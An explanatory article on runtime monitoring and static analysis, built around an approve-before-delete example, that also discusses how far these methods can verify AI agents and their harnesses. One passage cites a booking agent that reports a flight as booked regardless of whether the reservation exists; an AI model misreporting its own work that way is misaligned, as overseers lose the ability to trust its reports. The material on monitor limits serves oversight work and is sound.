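# Runtime monitoring and static analysis for verifying programs and AI agents

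## Two ways to check a program: reading it and watching it run

Runtime monitoring and static analysis are two families of methods for checking whether a computer program obeys a rule. A runtime monitor follows the program as it runs and reports any violation of the rule. A static analysis examines the code without running it and covers everything the code could do. Compiler writers were the first to use static analysis, and both methods were developed for ordinary software. Engineers now want to apply them to AI agents, which are language models that act on computers by calling functions and running code, but it is much less clear what either method can establish about an agent.

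### A program that deletes records

A small program can show the difference. It reads a number `x`, approves a record `r` if `x` is positive, and then deletes `r`.

```
read x
if x > 0:
    approve r
delete r
```

The rule is that the program must never delete a record before approving it. It's easy to see that the program can break this rule, because the deletion is outside the `if` and runs whether or not the record was approved.

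A *run* is one execution of a program, complete or still in progress. A run's observable steps are *events*, and the recorded sequence of events is its *trace*. With `x = 5`, the trace has three events: read 5, approve `r`, delete `r`. A monitor goes through them in order and stores the name of each approved record. When it reaches the deletion, it finds `r` in the store and correctly reports no violation for this run. With `x = -2`, the trace has only two events: read −2, delete `r`. The monitor reports a violation at the second, but only if someone enters −2 in the first place. If users only ever enter positive numbers, the defect can remain in the code for years without the monitor reporting a violation.

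A static analysis finds the problem without running the program on any input. The `if` splits the code into two paths, and the path for values of `x` that are not positive reaches the deletion without passing the approval. The analysis reports that path because `x` can take such values.

Runtime verification means checking a run against a formally stated property with a monitor, which software usually generates from the formal statement. The monitor's results depend on which events the trace contains. *Introduction to Runtime Verification*, by Bartocci, Falcone and colleagues, counts any observation about a system as an event and stresses that the choice of events determines which properties can be described. If a clerk approves records by signing a paper form, and nothing copies the signature into the trace, the monitor will report violations on proper deletions. It will also report nothing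 about deletions that bypass the recording.

### Safety and liveness

A *property* is a precise condition that every run must satisfy. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) models a run as an infinite sequence of states (a program that stops repeats its last state forever) and a property as the set of acceptable sequences. A program has the property if every sequence it can produce is in the set.

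Some properties have the form "this never happens". These are *safety properties*, and approve-before-delete is one. Write $\sigma$ for a run, $\sigma_i$ for its first $i$ states, and $\beta$ for any continuation. Then $P$ is a safety property if, for every run $\sigma$,

$$\sigma \notin P \;\Rightarrow\; \exists i\ \forall \beta:\ \sigma_i\beta \notin P.$$

In words, every violation happens at an identifiable point, and nothing afterwards can repair it. Once the program has deleted an unapproved record, approving the record a minute later makes no difference. A finite part of a run is therefore enough to show the violation.

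Other properties have the form "this eventually happens", for example "the program eventually deletes `r`" or "the program eventually stops". Alpern and Schneider call $P$ a *liveness property* if every finite beginning $\alpha$ still has some continuation that satisfies it:

$$\forall \alpha\ \exists \beta:\ \alpha\beta \in P.$$

No finite piece of a run can violate a property like that. A record that is still there after a year may go tomorrow. (A deadline changes matters: "the program deletes `r` within thirty days" is a safety property, because once the thirty days have passed nothing can bring them back.)

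A monitor has only a finite trace, so what it can report depends on this distinction. It can report that a run has violated a "never" requirement, but not that the run has satisfied it while the run may still continue. For an "eventually" requirement, the reverse is true. For some requirements, the monitor can report neither. Bartocci and colleagues give the pattern "whenever $p$ holds, $q$ holds in the future". Every finite trace has one continuation that satisfies this requirement and another that violates it, so the monitor never reaches a verdict.

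Many requirements mix the two kinds, and Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, "the program eventually deletes `r`, having approved it first" combines a safety property (no deletion before approval) with a liveness property (eventual deletion). To prove the general result, let $\bar P$ be the smallest safety property that contains $P$, and let $L$ contain every sequence except those in $\bar P$ but not in $P$. The intersection of $\bar P$ and $L$ is then $P$. If $L$ were not a liveness property, some finite beginning would have no continuation in $L$. All its continuations would then be in $\bar P$ but not in $P$, so removing them from $\bar P$ would leave a smaller safety property that still contains $P$, which contradicts the choice of $\bar P$. So every requirement has a safety part, whose violation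 we can detect from a finite trace, although the safety part of a pure liveness property forbids nothing.

### Misses, false alarms and the word "sound"

A check can fail by not reporting a violation (a *miss*) or by reporting one that doesn't exist (a *false alarm*). The clean run with `x = 5` is a miss if it is treated as a check of the whole program.

Putting the deletion inside a second `if x > 0` repairs the program, which now deletes `r` only when it has approved it. An analysis that follows the paths through the code but discards the value of `x` will raise a false alarm. It considers all four combinations of outcomes for the two tests, including one in which the program skips the approval and performs the deletion. No run can follow that path, because `x` does not change between the tests.

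There is little reason to discard this information for a single number, but real programs have far too many possible states to track. Ernst (2003) explains in *Static and dynamic analysis* that the analysis therefore replaces the full state with a compact abstraction, and its result must hold whatever the discarded details were. As a result, it often reports something weaker than the truth. For example, it may report only that a function returns a non-negative value when the function returns the absolute value of its argument.

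A static analysis is *sound* if it never passes a program that can violate the property. A pass therefore guarantees that the program satisfies the property, but a reported violation may be a false alarm.

In the literature, "sound" has nearly opposite meanings for runtime and static tools. Smaragdakis (2016), in *From Soundiness to Soundness*, warns that a sound runtime tool is typically one that reports only true bugs, while a sound static tool is one that catches all of them. Both uses keep the root meaning from logic, that whatever the tool reports is true. A runtime tool usually reports that there is a bug, and a static verifier usually reports that there are none. Huang, Meredith and Rosu (2014), in *Maximal Sound Predictive Race Detection with Control Flow Abstraction*, describe rival tools as "unsound, meaning that they report false positives". Xie, Naik and colleagues, in *Soundness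 and its Role in Bug Detection Systems*, instead use soundness to mean the ability to detect every error of a certain class. The static sense, that no bugs are missed, is the one to keep in mind.

Few static analysis tools are fully sound. According to Smaragdakis, no practical static analysis of whole programs is sound for a full programming language, because of features such as loading new code during a run or executing text as code. Many AI agents routinely execute newly written text as code. *In Defense of Soundiness* describes the dominant practice as treating soundness as an engineering choice. This makes commercial sense. Meyer, in *Soundness and completeness*, gives the golden rule of the trade as "false alarms kill an analyzer", and an analysis that assumes the worst about every difficult feature will produce many of them.

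### How far apart the two methods are

A monitor is usually described as giving an exact verdict on one run, and a static analysis as giving an approximate verdict on all runs. Ernst illustrates the difference with the problem of checking whether two pointers refer to the same place in memory. During a run, the machine can compare the pointers in a single cycle. Determining the answer from the code was beyond the state of the art when Ernst wrote, since even exponential-time algorithms were not always precise enough.

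He also argues that the two methods are more alike than they seem, because both directly consider only a subset of the possible runs. A monitor considers the runs somebody has performed, which are easy to list but hard to characterise. A static analysis considers a subset with a simple description, such as "all runs that go through each loop at most once", but it is hard to say which inputs produce those runs. With unlimited time and memory, the two methods would be equally accurate, since a monitor could watch every possible run and miss nothing, and an analysis could keep the full state of every run and raise no false alarms.

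The record program shows that this is true but not much help. If `x` is a 64-bit integer, there are about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$ possible inputs, and watching them all at a million runs per second would take more than half a million years. Two runs are enough, one where `x` is positive and one where it is zero or negative, but one has to read the code to know that.

An experiment supports the kinship between the two methods. In *Combined Static and Dynamic Analysis*, Artho and Biere wrote one checking algorithm for Java programs and applied it to both the code and live runs of seven benchmark programs. Its rule flagged the use of a shared value after a thread had given up the lock that protected it. The static version produced six reports and the runtime version one, and all seven were false alarms. On one program, the static version took 0.11 seconds and the runtime version 32.95. Monitors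 are meant to be exact, yet the runtime version had exact information about the run and still flagged a harmless value, which the static version also flagged. The problem is probably in the rule. A monitor can determine exactly whether a run breaks the rule as written, but that rule may not be quite what its author wanted.

Static tools can also be designed to avoid false alarms. Facebook's developers used one such tool, RacerD, to find data races (threads touching the same memory without coordination) before release. *A True Positives Theorem for a Static Race Detector* proves that, under certain assumptions, an idealised version of RacerD's analysis never raises a false alarm. The tradeoff is that RacerD misses some races.

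Ernst acknowledges that his argument leaves out how each method treats the runs it did not consider. A sound analysis assumes the worst about those runs, while someone who relies on a monitor typically ignores them. Ernst calls this distinction important but separate from his main point. Setting it aside is reasonable if the aim is to get researchers to borrow each other's techniques, but it is most of what matters to anyone who wants to know whether a program is safe to use.

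### What an AI agent adds

An agent has two very different parts, a language model and a *harness*, which is the ordinary software around the model. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) studies the source code of eleven such systems, most of them for programming work, and adopts the formula "agent = model + harness". At the centre of every harness is a loop. It sends the model the task and the history so far, and gets text back. If the text contains a *tool call*, a structured request to use a function such as sending an email or deleting a record, the harness executes it, adds the result to the history and repeats the loop. Mini-SWE-Agent, a research system, does this in roughly 100 lines of Python, while OpenAI's Codex has about 1.1 million lines of Rust. Static analysis can work on a harness of either size as it would on any other program.

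The model's behaviour, by contrast, comes from a huge collection of numerical weights set by training, and nobody can point to the weights that mean "approve before deleting". An analysis of the harness shows a call to the model followed by code that executes whatever comes back. Like `x` in the record program, the model's output is an input that could be anything.

Suppose an agent has one tool for approving records and another for deleting them. The agent's loop permits calls to them in any order, so a sound analysis must report that a record could be deleted without approval. This report is correct but not very useful, because it would be the same for a careful model and a reckless one. If the programmers change the delete tool to check for approval first and stop when there is none, the analysis can verify that the tool deletes only approved records, whatever the model outputs. This guarantee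 covers only deletions made through that tool, and the programmers learn nothing about the model from it.

Watching an agent run looks more promising, because its actions leave a trace. *Agent observability*, a guide from AAIF, a foundation for open agent software, notes that "a tool call is where model output becomes action" and recommends recording every model call and tool call in a run. The record has to show what happened, which may differ from the agent's own account. In an example from Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a booking agent ends by saying it has booked the flight, but success depends on whether the reservation exists in the database.

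There is also the problem that the input no longer fixes the run. One run of the record program with `x = -2` settles that input for good. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, who study agents that analyse data, write the agent's result as

$$Q = \mathcal{A}_r(D, \Xi),$$

where $r$ is the prompt, $D$ the data and $\Xi$ the randomness in the model's responses and possibly its tools. They hold the model, the tools and the settings fixed, and $\Xi$ remains. Anthropic works out what this does to reliability: an agent that succeeds at a task in 75% of runs succeeds three times in a row only about 42% of the time. For rare violations the arithmetic is less comfortable. An agent that deletes an unapproved record in one run out of a hundred will get through a hundred independent runs without a single violation about 37% of the time.

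A verdict also applies only to the versions of the model and harness that were checked, and may not hold if either changes. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) cites a test of 50 programming tasks in which the same model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, scored 2% (one task) in one harness and 12% (six tasks) in another. With so few tasks solved, the ratio means little, but *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) explains why such differences should be expected. A harness update can change which tools the model has, what history it receives and when the loop stops, without changing the model. Developers also update harnesses much more often than they retrain models.

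So static analysis can cover all of the harness but none of the reasons for the model's choices. A monitor can cover those choices only once they are recorded as events, one run at a time. Given these limits, can either method establish what such a system does?

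## How a runtime monitor reaches a verdict

To monitor a program, someone first writes the property in a formal language, and software translates it into a monitor. Extra code in the program, called *instrumentation*, sends the monitor an event at each relevant step. The monitor updates its memory after each event and returns a verdict. The approve-before-delete rule is simple enough to illustrate all of these steps.

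### Writing the property down

Bartocci and colleagues describe temporal logics as the most common languages for this purpose. The basic one is *linear temporal logic* (LTL), which adds operators about order in time to ordinary "and", "or" and "not". Four of them are enough for the approval rule and similar properties:

- $\mathsf{G}\,p$: $p$ holds at every point from now on.
- $\mathsf{F}\,p$: $p$ holds now or at some later point.
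- $p\ \mathsf{U}\ q$ ("until"): $q$ holds at some point, and $p$ holds at every point before that.
- $p\ \mathsf{W}\ q$ ("weak until"): the same, except that $q$ may never hold if $p$ holds forever.

For record 7, the approval rule is

$$\neg\mathit{delete}(7)\ \mathsf{W}\ \mathit{approve}(7).$$

The program must not delete record 7 before approving it, but it does not have to do either. The full rule applies the same requirement to every record.

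Some versions of LTL also have operators that refer to the past. If $\mathsf{O}\,p$ means "$p$ holds now or held at some earlier point", the rule becomes $\mathsf{G}(\mathit{delete}(7)\to\mathsf{O}\,\mathit{approve}(7))$. This is closer to how a programmer would think of the rule, because the check happens at the deletion.

It's easy to write a slightly different property from the one intended. Bartocci and colleagues use the example of a traffic light whose green light should be followed by red. A formula that requires red as the very next event works if the trace records only the lights, but once the trace includes button presses, a pedestrian pressing the button between green and red violates it.

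### Three verdicts

To check the trace approve(7), delete(7), delete(9), the monitor can store one bit per record instead of a list of approved records. A record's bit changes from 0 to 1 when the record is approved, and it must be 1 whenever the record is deleted.

| Event | Bit for 7 | Bit for 9 | Record 7 alone | Record 9 alone | All records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | 0 | 0 | inconclusive | inconclusive | inconclusive |
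| approve(7) | 1 | 0 | true | inconclusive | inconclusive |
| delete(7) | 1 | 0 | true | inconclusive | inconclusive |
| delete(9) | 1 | 0 | true | false | false |

For record 7 alone, the monitor can report after the first event that the run satisfies the rule for good. The rule only forbids deletions before the approval, and no later event can change what came before it. For all records together, the monitor can never report this, because the program might always go on to delete some other record that it hasn't approved. (This assumes an unlimited supply of records. If 7 and 9 were the only records that could ever exist, the monitor could report "true" once the program had approved both.)

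The verdicts in the table follow a definition by Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart (2011), in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*. Let $u$ be the finite trace so far, $\sigma$ any infinite continuation of it, and $\varphi$ the formula. The verdict on $u$ is

$$[u\models\varphi]=\begin{cases}\text{true} & \text{if } u\sigma \text{ satisfies } \varphi \text{ for every } \sigma,\\ \text{false} & \text{if } u\sigma \text{ violates } \varphi \text{ for every } \sigma,\\ \text{inconclusive} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

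With only two verdicts, the monitor would have to report the full rule as true after delete(7) and then retract that verdict one event later. *A Brief Account of Runtime Verification* (Leucker and Schallhart, 2008) addresses this with two requirements. *Impartiality* forbids a verdict of true or false while some continuation would still lead to a different one. *Anticipation* requires a verdict as soon as all continuations lead to the same one. Some older methods fail the second requirement because they work through the formula one event at a time. If a formula requires $p$ to both hold and not hold three steps from now, every run violates it, and a monitor that meets the requirement reports "false" before the first event. The older methods report it only at the fourth.

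Under this definition, "true" and "false" are final, so a monitor could stop after either, but users often want it to continue. A monitor for the full rule that stopped at delete(9) would miss a later unapproved deletion of record 11. Practical tools therefore either let the user reset the monitor after a violation or run a separate monitor for each record.

### From formula to monitor

A programmer could write the approval monitor by hand in a few lines. Writing monitors by hand is risky for longer formulas, because people rely on the verdicts and may not notice a mistake in the monitor. Bauer and colleagues give a procedure that produces a correct monitor from any LTL formula. The monitor runs two machines side by side. One tracks whether the run can still satisfy the formula, and the other tracks whether the run can still violate it.

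1. Write down the formula $\varphi$ and its negation $\neg\varphi$.
2. Translate each into a *Büchi automaton*. This is a machine with finitely many states that reads an infinite run and accepts it if it can pass through certain marked states infinitely often.
3. For each state, check whether the automaton could still accept some run from there. Remove the states from which it can't. If the automaton for $\varphi$ can read a finite trace and end in a remaining state, at least one continuation of the trace satisfies $\varphi$.
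4. Make both automata deterministic. The translation can produce automata with several possible next states for the same event, and the standard remedy is to keep track of the set of all states the automaton could be in.
5. Combine the two into one machine (their *product*), which feeds every event to both. It reports "false" when the automaton for $\varphi$ has dropped out, "true" when the automaton for $\neg\varphi$ has dropped out, and "inconclusive" while both are still going.
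6. Merge states that behave identically.

For record 7, the automaton for the rule has three states: waiting, approved and lost. An approval moves it from waiting to approved, and a deletion moves it from waiting to lost. Other events don't change its state, and it never leaves approved or lost. No run that reaches lost can satisfy the rule, so step 3 removes that state. The automaton for the negation also starts in a waiting state, but a deletion moves it to violated, and an approval moves it to a dead end that step 3 removes. Both automata are already deterministic. In the product, both are waiting at first, so the verdict is "inconclusive". After an approval, only the first automaton has a state left, so the verdict is "true". After a deletion, only the second does, so the verdict is "false". The finished monitor has three states, one for each verdict.

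Bauer and colleagues use a very similar rule from C++ programming, that no thread may start before the program has finished initialising. They write it with $\mathsf{U}$ instead of $\mathsf{W}$, so their property also requires the initialisation to finish at some point. The monitor has the same three states and gives the same verdicts, because the two properties differ only on runs in which neither event ever happens, and no finite trace can show that.

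Step 2 can make the automaton exponentially larger than the formula, and step 4 can add a second exponential, so a formula of length $n$ may need a monitor with about $2^{2^n}$ states. Some formulas do need that many. To check whether monitors grow this large in practice, Bauer and colleagues used a public collection of 447 temporal specifications of concurrent and reactive systems. The collection labelled 108 of these as LTL, and 97 were usable. For 54 of the 97, the number of states in the monitor was in the same range as the length of the formula. Their tool avoids the second exponential by postponing step 4 until the run, when it stores the current set of possible states instead of building the full deterministic machine.

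The other 43 monitors were even smaller. Each had a single state, whose verdict was "inconclusive".

### Properties that never get a verdict

A typical property of this kind is "every request is eventually answered", or

$$\mathsf{G}(\mathit{request}\to\mathsf{F}\,\mathit{answer}).$$

This is the "whenever $p$ holds, $q$ holds in the future" pattern again. After any finite trace, the program could answer all pending requests and make no more, or it could make a new request and never answer it. The verdict is therefore always "inconclusive".

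Pnueli and Zaks defined *monitorability* to separate such properties from the rest. A property is monitorable after a trace $u$ if some finite continuation $v$ would produce a verdict, that is, if $[uv\models\varphi]$ is true or false. It is monitorable if this holds for every $u$. The approval rule is monitorable because, as long as the monitor has no verdict, an unapproved deletion could still produce one. One way to check monitorability is to build the monitor and look for a state from which neither verdict is reachable. *A Note on Monitors and Büchi automata* (Diekert, Muscholl and Walukiewicz, 2015) shows that deciding monitorability is PSPACE-complete when the property is given as a Büchi automaton, so a method that is fast in every case is unlikely.

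So 43 of the 97 usable formulas in the collection were not monitorable at all. The specifications were written for designing systems, presumably without monitors in mind, so this proportion may not hold for rules that people want to monitor. Still, the result shows that people who write down what they want from a system will often ask for things that no monitor could confirm or refute.

The simplest fix is to add a deadline, which turns the requirement into a safety property. The monitor then needs a clock, because if the program crashes and sends no more events, a monitor that acts only on events will never detect that the deadline has passed. Another option is a weaker verdict. Leucker and Schallhart describe a four-valued logic that splits "inconclusive" into "presumably true" and "presumably false". For the request property, the monitor reports "presumably false" while a request is pending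 and "presumably true" otherwise. This may well be useful to an operator, but it isn't a verdict on the run, because the output can switch between the two values forever.

A monitor can miss violations of a property even when the property is called "monitorable". Suppose the program must never delete an unapproved record and must eventually send a report. Every trace can still end in an unapproved deletion, so the property is monitorable, but the monitor never detects a missing report. If the program never deletes an unapproved record, the verdict stays "inconclusive" forever, whether or not the program sends the report. *An Operational Guide to Monitorability* (Aceto, Achilleos and colleagues, 2019) uses a property of the same shape to show that published definitions disagree. The property is monitorable under Pnueli and Zaks's definition, but not under definitions that require a monitor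 to catch every violation or every satisfaction.

Aceto and colleagues respond by ranking properties according to what a monitor can guarantee for them. The weakest guarantee is that verdicts are never wrong, and every property is monitorable in this sense because a monitor can always return "inconclusive". The next level requires that at least one trace produces a verdict, and the level above that requires that a verdict always remains possible. The definition of Pnueli and Zaks can be read in either of these last two ways. A still stronger guarantee is that the monitor detects all violations, or all satisfactions. Anyone relying on a monitor to keep a system safe needs it to detect all violations, which it can do for safety properties if every relevant event reaches it.

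### Monitors that carry data

Plain LTL treats approve(7) as a single symbol with no parts. Covering all records would take a separate formula for each, and nobody knows the record numbers in advance. Leaving the numbers out doesn't work either. Leucker and Schallhart give the example of a program that should close every file it opens. A program that opens files A and B and then closes only A still satisfies the formula $\mathsf{G}(\mathit{open}\to\mathsf{F}\,\mathit{close})$, since a close follows each open.

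*Parametric monitoring* solves this by splitting the trace. Daian, Guth and colleagues describe a tool that does this, RV-Monitor, in *Runtime Verification at Work*. It sorts events by the object they concern and gives each slice its own small monitor. In the trace above, the slice for record 7 is approve(7), delete(7), which satisfies the rule. The slice for record 9 is delete(9), which violates it. The stored bits in the table were a simple version of the same technique.

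Memory use grows with the number of objects, because more objects require more small monitors. Discarding the bit for record 7 once the program has deleted that record saves memory. It is also necessary if the database later gives the number 7 to a new record. Otherwise the old approval would still count, and the monitor would miss an unapproved deletion of the new record.

Some rules also compare values and dates. For example, a user may delete a record only if a different user has approved it in the last 30 days. The slice for one record contains the right events, but the monitor has to compare users and times within it. *Metric first-order temporal logic* can express such rules. It adds quantifiers ("for every", "there is") and time limits to the temporal operators:

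$$\mathsf{G}\ \forall u,r.\ \big(\mathit{delete}(u,r)\to\exists v.\ v\neq u\,\wedge\,\mathsf{O}_{[0,30]}\,\mathit{approve}(v,r)\big).$$

Here $u$ and $v$ are users, $r$ is a record, and the interval $[0,30]$ restricts the search to the last 30 days. MonPoly, a tool from ETH Zurich that researchers have also run on recorded agent traces, can monitor rules written in a large part of this logic. It reads a log of timestamped events and lists the combinations of values that break the rule, such as the user and the record in a forbidden deletion. It keeps tables of the values it may still need, and the 30-day limit lets it drop older approvals. Operators that refer to the future must also have a time limit, or the tool might have to wait forever before reaching a verdict on a single event.

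### Connecting the monitor to the program

The monitor can only work with the events it receives, so someone has to add code that sends them. Programmers can do this by hand. Daian and colleagues show a monitor for a common Java rule that a program must check whether a list has another element before fetching it. They put the monitoring calls into a wrapper, so the tool checks only the lists that the programmer has wrapped. Their test program checks once and then fetches four elements, and the monitor reports three violations. The list has exactly four elements, so the program's result is still correct. As with Artho and Biere's locking rule, the monitor correctly reports violations that did no harm.

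Tools can also insert the code automatically. In *aspect-oriented programming*, the user describes a set of places in the program, such as "every call to the delete function", and the code to add there. A separate tool then inserts the code at those places before or during compilation. Other tools modify the compiled program, sometimes while it is running.

A monitor's verdict can depend on whether the added code runs before or after the call it reports. In an example from Bartocci and colleagues, code added to a small banking program logs every withdrawal just before it happens. The withdrawal function refuses if the balance is too low, so the log will also contain withdrawals that never took place. For the approval rule, the approval event should come after the approval has succeeded, because a failed attempt would otherwise set the bit to 1. The deletion event should come before the deletion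 if the monitor is meant to prevent it.

In *offline monitoring*, the program writes its events to a file and the monitor reads the file after the run. The monitor can run slowly and even read the trace backwards, but it reports a violation too late to prevent it. An *online* monitor works during the run, so it has to process events one at a time with limited memory. If it is *synchronous*, the program waits after each event until the monitor has finished. An *asynchronous* monitor lets the program continue, which slows the program down less but can delay the report until after the damage is done. To block an action before it takes effect, a monitor has to be synchronous, at least for that action.

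All of this takes time and memory. The instrumentation runs at every event, even an irrelevant one. The monitor has to find the right slice and update it, and a synchronous monitor also makes the program wait. The extra work can also change the program's behaviour. When several threads run at once, a small delay may change their order, and some bugs appear or disappear depending on whether the monitor is running. Offline monitoring avoids the overhead of checking during the run but not the overhead of recording.

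One way to save time is to record only a sample of the events, which leaves gaps in the trace.

### Missing and misordered events

Losing an event on the way to the monitor has the same effect as never recording it. Without approve(7), the monitor raises a false alarm, and without delete(9), it misses the only real violation. Misordered events cause both errors too. If delete(7) arrives before approve(7), the monitor raises a false alarm. If the program did delete first, swapping the two events hides the violation.

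The verdicts defined earlier only allow for uncertainty about the future, and with lost events the past is uncertain as well. Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, a set of lecture notes, extends the definition to cover this. The monitor may report "true" only if the property holds on every run that is consistent with the observations, and "false" only if it fails on every such run. What remains for the approval rule depends on which events can disappear without leaving a sign:

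| Events that may be missing | Can the monitor report "true" for a record? | Can it report "false" for a record? |
|---|---|---|
| none | yes | yes |
| approvals | yes | no |
| deletions | no | yes |
| approvals and deletions | no | no |

If approvals can go missing, a deletion with no recorded approval doesn't prove a violation, because the approval may have been lost. If deletions can go missing, an approval no longer shows that the program complied, because the program may have deleted the record before the approval. If both can go missing, the monitor never reaches a verdict. An ordinary monitor would still report violations, but nobody could tell which were real.

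A monitor can conclude more when a lost event leaves a visible gap. Bollig compares two systems with an error that the observer cannot see directly. In one, the step with the error looks like any other step, so the observer can never tell that the error occurred. In the other, the step looks empty, so an observer who counts steps can infer the error. In practice, numbering the events serves the same purpose. A monitor that receives events 1, 2 and 4 can detect that event 3 is missing. Suppose events 1 and 2 are approve(7) and delete(7), and event 4 is delete(9). The verdict on record 7 stands, but the missing event may have been approve(9), so the verdict on record 9 has to stay "inconclusive".

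Knowledge of the program can also fill gaps. Cimatti, Tian and Tonetta (2019) point out that runtime verification usually assumes the monitor can observe everything, and that engineers almost always know something about the system, such as from design models. If they know that the program sends a certain email only after an approval, the email shows that the approval took place even if the approval event was lost. The verdict can be wrong if that assumption is false, and a change to the program can make it false without anyone updating the monitor. When only statistical knowledge is available, some methods estimate what probably happened in the gaps and report the probability that the run satisfies the property instead of a verdict.

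Events from several machines are especially hard to put in order because the machines' clocks may differ and messages can arrive out of order. The monitor may then be able to establish only part of the order, for instance that one machine approved record 7 before record 8, but not whether another machine deleted record 7 before or after its approval. By Bollig's rule, the monitor should report a verdict only if every possible order leads to the same one. It could also hold events back for a while in case an earlier one arrives late, but a synchronous monitor can't do this for long because the program is waiting for the verdict.

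## How static analysis reaches a verdict from code alone

A static analysis has no trace, so it can't lose events, but it has to account for every run the code allows. It does this by executing the program on descriptions of many values at once, such as "`x` is between 1 and 10". Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced the standard theory of this technique, *abstract interpretation*, in 1977. The theory explains when a conclusion about the descriptions also holds for every real run.

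### Running a program on ranges

One of the simplest descriptions is an *interval*, which gives a lower and an upper bound for a variable. To check the approve-before-delete rule, the analysis also tracks the possible values of the record's approval bit (0 before the approval, 1 after it). It then proceeds as follows:

1. Replace the starting values with abstract ones. An input that could be any number becomes $(-\infty,\infty)$, and the approval bit starts as $\{0\}$.
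2. Apply an abstract version of each instruction. Adding 1 to a variable adds 1 to both of its bounds, and a test such as `x > 0` cuts off the part of the interval that fails it.
3. Where two paths meet, *join* their results by taking the smallest interval that contains both. The join of $[0,2]$ and $[5,6]$ is $[0,6]$, which includes 3 and 4 although neither path produces them.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 around each loop until nothing changes. The result is a *fixpoint*.

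For the analysis to be sound, each abstract instruction must cover everything the real instruction can do. Let $\gamma(X)$ be the set of real states that the abstract state $X$ describes, $F$ the effect of an instruction on real states, and $F^\sharp$ its abstract version. The condition is

$$F(\gamma(X))\subseteq\gamma(F^\sharp(X)).$$

In words, if we run the instruction on any state that $X$ describes, the abstract result must describe the state we end up in. It may also describe states that no run can reach, and false alarms come from these states.

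In the original record program, `x` is in $[1,\infty)$ and the bit is 1 on the path with the approval. On the other path, `x` is in $(-\infty,0]$ and the bit is 0. After the join, `x` could be anything and the bit could be 0 or 1, so the analysis correctly reports a possible unapproved deletion. The repaired program puts the deletion inside a second `if x > 0`, but the analysis still reports a possible unapproved deletion, which is now a false alarm. The second test restores $[1,\infty)$ for `x`, but the join has already lost the information that a positive `x` goes with a bit of 1. Keeping the two paths separate would remove the false alarm, though the number of cases can double with every `if`.

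Apart from the joins, static analysis is quite close to ordinary execution, so Artho and Biere could use the same checking algorithm for both this and runtime monitoring. At each step, the algorithm processes one exact state in the monitor or a description of many states in the static analysis.

### A loop from 0 to 100

In the next program, a counter goes from 0 to 100 before the approval:

```
i = 0
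while i < 100:
    i = i + 1
if i == 100:
    approve r
delete r
```

Every run approves `r`, because `i` is always exactly 100 after the loop. To establish this, the analysis tracks an interval for `i` just before the test `i < 100`, starting with $[0,0]$. One trip around the loop produces 1, and the join gives $[0,1]$. The next trip gives $[0,2]$. *Tutorial on Static Inference of Numeric Invariants by Abstract Interpretation* (Miné, 2017) works through such a loop and reaches $[0,100]$ after 101 steps, when another trip changes nothing. With a limit of a billion, this would take about a billion steps, and with no limit the analysis would never finish.

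*Widening* avoids the long wait by jumping ahead. If a bound has moved outwards since the last trip, widening replaces it with infinity. For an old interval $[a,b]$ and a new one $[c,d]$, the result $[a,b]\mathbin{\nabla}[c,d]$ has

$$\text{lower bound}=\begin{cases}a&\text{if }a\le c\\-\infty&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}\qquad\text{upper bound}=\begin{cases}b&\text{if }b\ge d\\+\infty&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

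After the first pass through the loop, the upper bound has moved from 0 to 1, so widening gives $[0,0]\mathbin{\nabla}[0,1]=[0,\infty)$. Each bound can jump to infinity only once, so the process always ends.

The new interval is sound but too large. Leaving the loop requires `i >= 100`, which cuts $[0,\infty)$ down to $[100,\infty)$. This interval still includes 101, and the program would skip the approval if `i` were 101, so the analysis would raise a false alarm.

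*Narrowing* recovers some of the lost precision. The analysis goes through the loop once more, starting from $[0,\infty)$. The test reduces the interval to $[0,99]$, the addition gives $[1,100]$, and the join with the starting value gives $[0,100]$. Narrowing replaces an infinite bound with the newly computed one and keeps finite bounds unchanged. This is safe because $[0,\infty)$ covers every value `i` can take, so the result of one more pass, joined with the starting value, does too.

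| Stage | Before the test | After `i < 100` | After `i = i + 1` | After the loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First trip | $[0,0]$ | $[0,0]$ | $[1,1]$ | not reached |
| After widening | $[0,\infty)$ | $[0,99]$ | $[1,100]$ | $[100,\infty)$ |
| After narrowing | $[0,100]$ | $[0,99]$ | $[1,100]$ | $[100,100]$ |

The path that skips the approval is now impossible, so the analysis passes the program. The analysis would need no more steps if the limit were a billion. Sutre's *Exercises on Range Analysis with Widening/Narrowing, with Solutions* gives a similar case in which a program counts past 100 and then asserts that the counter is below 150. The analysis can't rule out a failure after widening alone, but it can after narrowing.

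Narrowing doesn't always help. Miné's loop also raises a second counter in step with the first, but never tests it. The interval for the second counter is still $[0,\infty)$ at the exit, although its value there is always 100. Intervals describe each variable separately, so they can't express that the two counters are equal.

### A false alarm from multiplication

The same weakness can appear with a single variable. Suppose `x` is a whole number between −3 and 3:

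```
read x
if x * x >= 0:
    approve r
delete r
```

A square is never negative, so every run approves `r` before deleting it. The interval rule for multiplication takes the smallest and largest products of the bounds:

$$[a,b]\times[c,d]=[\min(ac,ad,bc,bd),\ \max(ac,ad,bc,bd)].$$

Here both intervals are $[-3,3]$. The four products are 9, −9, −9 and 9, so the result is $[-9,9]$. The test appears able to fail for a value such as −9, so the analysis reports that an unapproved deletion is possible, although it can never happen.

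The multiplication rule treats the two factors as independent, so the analysis loses the information that they are the same variable. The rule is still correct, because −9 would be possible if the program multiplied `x` by a different variable in the same range.

One remedy is to split the range at zero. The interval $[-3,-1]$ times itself is $[1,9]$, and $[0,3]$ times itself is $[0,9]$. Their join is $[0,9]$, which removes the false alarm. But this split would not be enough for the test `x - x == 0`, because $[0,3]-[0,3]$ is $[-3,3]$. Developers can add a special rule for this pattern too, but other patterns would need their own rules.

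They can also choose a different abstraction. Miné gives a program that computes a remainder by subtracting `B` from `R` as long as `R >= B`. An analysis that tracks only signs can't show that `R` stays non-negative, because the difference of two non-negative numbers can have either sign. An analysis that tracks linear inequalities between variables can, because it records that `R >= B`, but it is slower. Even a crude abstraction can sometimes do better than intervals. Sutre gives a program that tests `x != 0` and then immediately asserts it. An interval containing −1 and 1 must also contain 0, so the interval analysis can't verify the assertion, while a sign analysis that has a "non-zero" value can.

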